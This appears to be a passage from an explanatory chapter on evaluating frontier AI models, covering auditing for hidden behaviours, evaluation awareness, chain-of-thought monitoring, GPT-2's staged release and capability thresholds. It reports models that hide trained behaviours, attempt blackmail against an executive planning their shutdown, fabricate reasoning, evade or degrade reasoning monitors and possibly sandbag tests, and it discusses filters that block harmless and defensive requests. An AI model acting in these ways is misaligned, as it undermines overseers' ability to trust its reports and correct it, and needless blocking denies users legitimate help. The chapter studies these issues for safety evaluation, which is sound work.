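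Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers gave the agent various tools in addition to ordinary chat:

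| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| a helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| a helper model that writes the beginnings of many answers | 51.6% |
| transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all examined models from the outside. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. Other tools that look inside the model helped on some of the easier models but not on the harder ones.

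Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools could produce good evidence but didn't help because the agent seldom used them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A skilled human might do better with the same tools. The comparison also predates the J-lens. Results depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped far less with models that had learned from examples. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring problem would resemble.

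In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected an "MRI for AI", a dependable scan for faults in even very advanced models, within five to ten years. The AuditBench results fall far short of the first goal. They also show how hard it will be to tell when anyone has reached it, because researchers would need a complete list of a model's problems to know whether they had detected most of them, and they have such a list only when they planted the problems themselves.

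### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens the validity of any evaluation because the model may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI saw evaluation awareness rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

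Suppose that a model never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, and misbehaves at a rate r in the rest. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × r

If a rose from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate would fall by about 19%, although the model would behave no better in real use. A developer comparing two versions of the model could easily mistake the drop for progress.

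Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model stated that it was in a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers removed the patterns that the J-lens associates with words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

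By the 3/n rule, no failures in 180 independent tests would give a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate. After the change, the failure rate was more than four times that. The bound applied to a model that usually detected it was being tested, so nobody should have used it for one that didn't.

The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail in real life either. The 180 runs came from only six versions of the scenario, and removing the patterns may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested. In the large majority of the altered runs, the model still refused, arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever the situation. But the experiment shows that recognising the test was one cause of the perfect record.

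Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this can miss cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some false search results that an auditor had planted, and didn't say why. The J-lens list at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

### Written reasoning as evidence

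A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, and it can contain part of the real computation. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, suppressing the J-lens patterns harmed the model's performance on school mathematics less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it didn't have to keep every intermediate result in its activations.

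OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI has tried to reward models for their results without judging their reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

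Written reasoning can still mislead. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, while its written reasoning looked like a calculation. In a 2025 paper mentioned by Gizmodo, Pachocki and other researchers described reading a model's reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor it.

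In March 2026 OpenAI saw its models' limited control over what they wrote in their reasoning as one reason for trust. OpenAI didn't know why their control was limited, or whether this would last. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

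OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when asked, but reveal much less about what it does unprompted. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that its behaviour is closer to what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

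The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would receive half as many flags even though both models misbehaved equally often. When a monitor relies on a model's reasoning, a fall in monitorability therefore makes a drop in flags weaker evidence of better behaviour. Tests that look only at actions avoid this problem. OpenAI's own evaluations found that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol, while AISI's test with simulated targets found the reverse.

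Pachocki calls OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring "progressively diminishing". One reason he gives is that models now reason while they communicate with people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise much of that communication. Another is that models have become much better at solving problems without writing anything down, so a chain of thought can be accurate and still leave out most of what the model worked out.

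Design changes could leave people with even less of a model's reasoning to read. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and Pachocki wants further scaling to go only as far as confidence in safety allows.

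### Is behavioural testing enough?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do, but may not need to know how it does it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone could explain how it worked, because they had seen its effects in patients. Interpretability researchers also rely on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answers as the most important check on their explanations. In AuditBench, asking a model better questions was more effective than looking inside it. On this view, a developer with limited time before a release should spend it on more and harder tests.

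Behavioural evidence is convincing when a test finds something. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, and a developer doesn't need to know how it did so before restricting access. Similarly, when a model gives a harmful answer that its safeguards should have prevented, the answer shows that they failed.

The aspirin comparison fails when a test finds nothing, because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested. Amodei compares using outward behaviour to detect deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would depend on them. Sonnet 4.5's record of no blackmail in 180 runs was accurate, but more runs of the same test would probably have made it look more reassuring without making it more relevant to real use.

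Current interpretability tools miss too much to fill that gap by themselves. They are more useful for checking the evaluations. Before relying on a result that shows no problems, a developer can look inside the model for signs that it recognised the evaluation, suppress them, and run the evaluation again. If the result changes, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, the developer should give the original score little weight when deciding whether to release the model. If it doesn't change, the developer has somewhat better grounds for trusting the score, and the check doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

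## What is staged release, and what did the first trial with GPT-2 show?

A developer that has tested a model and looked inside it still doesn't know what people will do with it. Staged release is a way to find out gradually. The developer gives a few people access, or gives everyone a weaker version, and uses what it learns to decide on the next step. OpenAI made the first well-known attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model tiny by current standards.

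### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could translate, summarise and answer questions a little, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks. Its main novelty was its writing. When researchers gave it two sentences about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story that quoted a biologist from the University of La Paz. It usually needed a few tries to produce something good, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

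OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam, and it allowed for uses it couldn't yet anticipate. Over the next nine months it released the other three:

| Release in 2019 | Weights | OpenAI's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | unsure whether holding back the rest was right |
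| May | 355 million | riskier than the smallest, but many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | new findings or misuse could still change the plan for the largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | only slightly more convincing to readers than the previous size |

The risk of misuse was only one motive. Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral study of how AI researchers share their work. A senior member of OpenAI told him that the decision was also symbolic. The company expected progress to accelerate and wanted to change publication habits before they mattered a great deal, even if this looked like a joke in 2019. OpenAI also expected competition and wanted to speak first, because in January 2019 Google researchers had listed long, realistic articles among the exciting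 uses of a similar method.

GPT-2's release was partly a practice run, and OpenAI was still working out its strategy. In its February announcement, the company promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first described its approach as staged release in May, when it published the next model.

### What OpenAI and its partners learned

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models before their release. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the text from a model fine-tuned on a particular subject.

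In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the model's samples, as a disinformation operation would. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

In November a similar survey had the opposite effect. Readers gave text from the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, text from the 774-million model 6.72, and text from the largest model 6.91. The last increase was only 0.19 points, which OpenAI said made it "more inclined" to release the largest model. In August the company had compared the model's writing with a newspaper's, but in November it compared one model with the next smaller one, which was already public. The November comparison is reasonable for estimating the harm that one more release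 would add, but a developer that relies on it alone can approve any number of small increases without considering their total effect. An average score also doesn't show how many attempts someone needs to get a convincing article, which affects the cost of producing propaganda in bulk.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for them. This was the most direct evidence that publishing the weights was risky, because OpenAI could not stop people from retraining a model they had downloaded.

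OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. If few of a website's posts were machine-written, most of the posts that such a detector flagged would be written by people. Suppose that 1% of a million posts come from a machine, and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. With an error rate of 0.1%, that share would fall to 9%. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

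Finally, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This was weak evidence of safety, because people ran the model on their own computers and OpenAI could see only what they chose to make public. OpenAI could not calculate the 3/n bound, for example, because it had no count of uses.

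### Other groups had the same model

Staged release could delay access to GPT-2's abilities only if other groups held back too. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Several followed its lead. Hugging Face, which strongly supported open publication, said it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news.

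In June an undergraduate in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy described how propagandists might use it, but didn't fully convince him. Then a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about far more powerful systems, argued that GPT-2 would do little harm, but that its staged release was a step towards the norms of caution the field would need before more dangerous systems arrived. This persuaded Leahy not to publish. He later said that people in the field habitually mocked researchers who held back their work, and that he had been part of the problem. His model was also much weaker than he had thought.

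Two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August. Google had given them cloud computing worth about $500,000, and it gained publicity for its AI chips, which at the time made models like GPT-2 much easier to train. One of the students told Shevlane that they had wasted most of the computing, and that a patient person could have trained such a model for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion weights that was easier to steer towards a chosen style or topic.

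Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download something comparable to the full GPT-2.

By November, these copies limited what OpenAI could achieve by acting on any finding. The credibility scores influenced the final release, and a senior OpenAI member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models did too. The propaganda study and the weak detector were both reasons for caution, but even if there had been clear evidence of misuse, withholding OpenAI's copy would not have kept this ability from extremists, who could have used other sources. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

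### What critics objected to

Some researchers read the February announcement as advertising. GPT-2's perplexity on one standard test was only 0.8 better than the previous record, and one critic mocked the idea that this made it dangerous. Others complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release because few people had argued that side carefully, but it left open whether OpenAI had made the right choice. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

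The objection with the most practical force was that staged release denied researchers the access they needed. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI wanted to study machine-written disinformation, but OpenAI offered them only a restricted demonstration, without the weights or the largest model. They built their own model, Grover, in about two months. It wrote fake news better than GPT-2, and they adapted it into a detector. The Brown students had also initially wanted to study GPT-2. Restricting access gave researchers a reason to make copies, which undermined OpenAI's plan.

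Wider access would have helped OpenAI too. According to Shevlane, a member of its policy team warned in April 2019 that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. But one of the researchers who wanted wider access admitted to Shevlane that by the time open study has shown that someone can misuse a model, it is too late to withhold it.

### From model sizes to levels of access

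GPT-3, which followed in 2020, cost far more to train, so fewer outsiders could copy it. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let selected users query the model through an API. According to Shevlane, a member of OpenAI's policy team reasoned that a company that spends millions on training and then uploads the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use the model. A developer could now stage a release by changing who had access to a model, and on what terms, instead of publishing larger and larger versions.

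Irene Solaiman, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), set out the options more systematically. She had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face. Her gradient has six levels:

- *Fully closed*: only the developer can study the model, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
- *Gradual or staged*: the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
- *Hosted*: people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers, as with Midjourney.
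- *API access*: other software can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer monitors use.
- *Downloadable*: people can run the weights themselves, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
- *Fully open*: everything is public, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together.

More open releases make outside research easier and control harder. Among the models from 2018 to 2022 that Solaiman examined, restricted access became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies.

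Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, because a developer can move through several of the other levels in stages. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it hosted first and planned to publish the weights for later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

A developer can stage at least five things, often in combination:

| What changes between stages | What the developer can learn | Whether it can go back |
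|---|---|---|
| model size | how people use a weaker model, and how results change with size | only if it has kept the weights |
| user group | what chosen testers or customers find | it can end access, unless users hold the weights |
| features, such as fine-tuning or tools | which new uses and risks each feature brings | yes, though customers may depend on the feature |
| safeguards, such as filters | how often they block honest users, and how attackers get past them | yes, for future use |
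| availability of weights | what people build when they can retrain the model | no |

Reversing a stage of release doesn't undo all of its effects. A company can close an account, but it can't take back the propaganda or stolen data that the account's owner already has.

What a developer learns at one stage may also not apply to the next. A small model may lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous, so six months without incident with the small model is weak evidence that the large one is safe. Trusted users create a similar problem because the more carefully a company selects them, the less they resemble the people it is worried about. They may also withhold embarrassing results to avoid losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, and that outside audits take place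 during the staged release.

### The control dilemma

The philosopher David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

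OpenAI faced a quick version of this dilemma with GPT-2. In February 2019 it could have kept every copy of the model to itself, but it knew almost nothing about how people would use it. By November it had surveys, a propaganda study and nine months of observation, but by then anyone could download a rival model. Developers use staged release to try to learn about a model faster than they lose control of it. API access helps because the developer keeps control for longer, although customers who build products on a model will resist losing access to it.

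### When a stage is informative

People need to use the model enough, and in varied enough ways, for problems to appear. Suppose that 1,000 early users each send 20 queries a day for two weeks, or 280,000 in all. A failure that happens once in a million queries would have only a 24% chance of appearing. How varied the uses are can matter more than the number of queries. In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and worried mainly about surveillance. Outsiders connected CLIP to image generators and used it to steer pictures towards a written description. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that the company had not paid much attention to that possible use.

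The developer also has to notice failures when they happen. If its monitoring detects half of all failures, its chance of catching the one-in-a-million failure in those two weeks drops to about 13%. People used GPT-2 in varied ways, since anyone could download the smaller models, but OpenAI couldn't see most of that use.

In a decision rule, the developer specifies beforehand which results would delay or cancel the next stage. In May 2019 OpenAI listed the factors it had considered, including ease of use, likely replication, evidence of misuse and demand for good uses, but it gave no weights or limits. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use "could change" its plan, without specifying which findings or how much malicious use. A simple rule would have been to pause whenever the credibility score rose by more than half a point over the previous size. That would have delayed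 the 774-million-parameter model, which scored 0.65 points higher than its predecessor, but not the largest model. The rule may be a bad one, but outsiders could have criticised it in advance and checked whether OpenAI followed it.

Finally, the developer must be able to stop the release. OpenAI could withhold its next model, but it couldn't recall the earlier ones or control other groups. Solaiman writes that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes weeks or months, sometimes years, so a company that has already announced a launch for next week can respond to little besides obvious emergencies.

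### Does staging help when each model is a small step?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, doubts that staged release is as valuable as people often say. When he wrote, new models rarely did much more than existing ones, so he saw little need to smooth out the jumps. He also argued that staging would be nearly superfluous for a company that did well at drawing out dangerous abilities in tests, leaving a safety margin, resisting jailbreaks and monitoring use. He didn't think any company was doing all of this very well, and he expected staging to matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. He tentatively advised companies to launch frontier models without offering fine-tuning or powerful harnesses, or to give those features only to users they could watch closely.

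One reader accepted that a model barely better than its predecessors needs no staged release, provided that broader testing would find no new kinds of vulnerability, but thought it sensible to restrict access briefly while the company checked this. The reader thought the case for staging was strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, since staging at least prevents it from doing so on the first day. A company may struggle to withhold harnesses, because users normally build their own, but it can hold back its private harness, which may work better because the company trained the model to use it.

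The assumption that each release is a small step no longer always holds, as Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability showed. Developers may also misjudge the size of a step before release. For example, a company that had tried GPT-6 Astra only in the weaker of ARC Prize's two harnesses would have badly underestimated what the model's first users could do with it.

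## How do capability thresholds turn uncertain test results into decisions?

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it never specified which findings would make it stop. Developers now try to decide this in advance by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to holding a model back. But test scores are only lower bounds on a model's ability, so developers also have to decide how to act when a model might be above a threshold.

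### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat scenario, a specific account of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. Suppose a person with basic scientific training wants to make a known biological weapon. Textbooks contain much of the theory, so the developer asks what would still stop this person. OpenAI's answer is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge people gain by doing the work and the ability to diagnose failed experiments.

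The developer then describes the threshold in words. OpenAI's "High" level in biology concerns novices who want to make a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns experts who want to make a new one. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about failed experiments. For each test OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the level. On three of its four tests for the High level, this is the score that only a fifth of experts would beat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

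| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra often refused to answer because OpenAI had trained it to. On the tacit knowledge test, it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided another 16. Counting those 16 as successes moves the score from well below the threshold to well above it. OpenAI calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound, but it corrects only for the questions Astra refused or avoided. Better elicitation could also turn some of the six wrong answers into right ones.

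With three adjusted scores above the line and one below it, OpenAI decided to treat Astra "precautionarily" as High. It added that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the conclusion. No formula connects the four scores to the decision, so OpenAI still has to use judgement when it applies the thresholds.

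The thresholds for the Critical level are less certain. In one test, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package, and its score is the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.53. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for three newer tests is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell below the thresholds on all four tests, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and banning accounts.

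A careful developer also leaves a safety margin by acting at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. The margin allows for weak elicitation and for improvements that users discover after the test.

### Three company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies. Eight set conditions for halting development plans, and seven address elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do both in METR's count, but their rules differ:

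| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What triggers an assessment | regular risk reports, and models much more capable than those already covered | the planned release of a frontier model, or a large jump in ability | early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold |
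| Who decides | company leadership, with outside review of some reports | company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | an internal governance body |
| What follows | safeguards for the threshold reached, and a public account of the remaining risk | safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | security and deployment measures, and approval of a safety case before broad release |

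OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A model rated Critical is dangerous enough that OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. The Decoder reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's management on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that management makes the final decision.

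Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes as levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional protection. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level (Google DeepMind, 2025), so part of its safety margin comes from acting early. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must review a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) before Google can deploy the model broadly.

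Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with a standard set of safeguards. Under the policy as of May 2025, the company could deploy a model under the lower standard only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The current policy (Anthropic, 2026) is built around a safety roadmap and published risk reports, and the safety levels now appear in an appendix.

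Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

### When uncertainty triggers safeguards

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer adds safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold. The developer does not wait for proof that the model is dangerous, because a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

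Suppose the threshold is 50% on some test, and the model scores 42%. On earlier models, better prompting, tools and training later added between 5 and 15 percentage points. The best attainable score is then probably between

42 + 5 = 47% and 42 + 15 = 57%

The threshold falls inside this range, so the developer can't claim that the model is below it. If every gain between 5 and 15 points is equally likely, the model is above the threshold whenever the gain is at least 8 points:

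(15 − 8) ÷ (15 − 5) = 70%

The measured score is below the threshold, but the model is more likely than not above it. To rule this out based on past gains, the developer would need a score below 50 − 15 = 35%, which is a safety margin of 15 points. Chance adds more uncertainty. On a test of 100 independent tasks, a score of 42% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the true average could reach 50% even without better elicitation.

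Future gains can also be larger than past ones. In the experiments by Kojima and colleagues, adding one sentence to the prompt raised a score by 61 points. A developer whose earlier models gained at most 15 points knows only that nobody found a larger gain on those models.

Whether to act on a 70% chance, or on a much smaller one, depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the average cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth applying when

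p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M). Suppose that an unnecessary set of safeguards costs $20 million in engineering and lost business, and that a missed danger costs $1 billion on average, counting the many cases in which nobody attacks. The developer should then act whenever the chance is above about 2%. At 70%, safeguards would be worthwhile even if a missed danger cost only half as much as a false alarm.

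Much of the harm from false alarms falls on users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it set the filters conservatively and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust. If they are equally robust, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

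Some false alarms make the world less safe by blocking defenders' work. Security teams write small demonstration attacks to prove that a flaw is real and urgent to fix. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program that gives approved defenders fewer restrictions, so a defender without approval loses nearly all of that help. Monitoring also uses computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%.

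A missed danger is harder to price, because the first attack might be a catastrophe, and a filter added afterwards would come too late.

### How companies have used the rule

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model. In one trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people using only the internet. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters aimed at such weapons and stronger protection against theft of its weights.

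Two months later OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 the company extended the approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Again it had no proof that the model had reached the High level, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out.

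None of these decisions stopped a release. The companies had already prepared the safeguards, so it was fairly easy to apply them while the test results were still uncertain. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because it might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from evidence only a few days old that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use in which the model could act on its own.

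OpenAI then spent more than three weeks checking whether the alarm was justified. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but the score was hard to trust because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

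Experts also gave Astra no ideas as they watched it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took over the operating system within 12 hours.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. The evidence from one browser and one operating system falls short of "many" systems, and Irregular, the outside tester, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's conclusion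 is therefore plausible but required some extrapolation. Waiting for firmer proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for at least those three weeks.

OpenAI judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, and launched the model publicly two days later, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Anthropic has handled its upper biological threshold, CB-2, differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model underlying both above CB-1 but below CB-2, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Later in September, it also placed Claude Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds.

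Some uncertainty about CB-1 was enough to trigger safeguards for Opus 4, while some uncertainty about CB-2 was not enough for Fable 5.1. The two decisions could still be consistent, because the degree of uncertainty matters. A 40% chance of being above a threshold is different from a 2% chance, and a developer that acted on every doubt could never place a model below a threshold. But neither company attached a probability to its doubt in these decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether either applied one standard throughout. It may also have been easier to act on doubt when the safeguards were ready.

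The same problem arose with the November 2026 models. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that the teams' results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold.

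OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also rated the model High in AI self-improvement, its first such rating for a publicly released model. In September, GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of that level after solving 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's High-level biology scores fell slightly, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. This is speculation, but a threshold is of little use if the model can influence the results used to judge whether it has crossed it.

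### The EU Code of Practice

European law now also affects how companies test. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that might pose society-wide risks.

Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. They must try to avoid underestimating a model and reduce the risk that it deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. Suggested methods include fine-tuning the model and giving it more computing power, better tools and a better harness. The effort should match what realistic attackers could manage, so a company that expects criminals to build a harness can't test with a bare prompt.

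The code requires companies to run open-ended tests as well as fixed ones, to look for unexpected behaviour and for abilities that nobody had listed. This is the part of the code that deals most directly with the understanding gap, because a threshold can cover only dangers that someone has already imagined.

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin should account for weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, improvements in the model after testing, and the chance that safeguards fail. In the example above, a company with past gains of 5 to 15 points would struggle to defend a margin of zero. But the code doesn't require a margin of 15 points, and the company could argue for 5.

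OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. It still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

### Objections and replies

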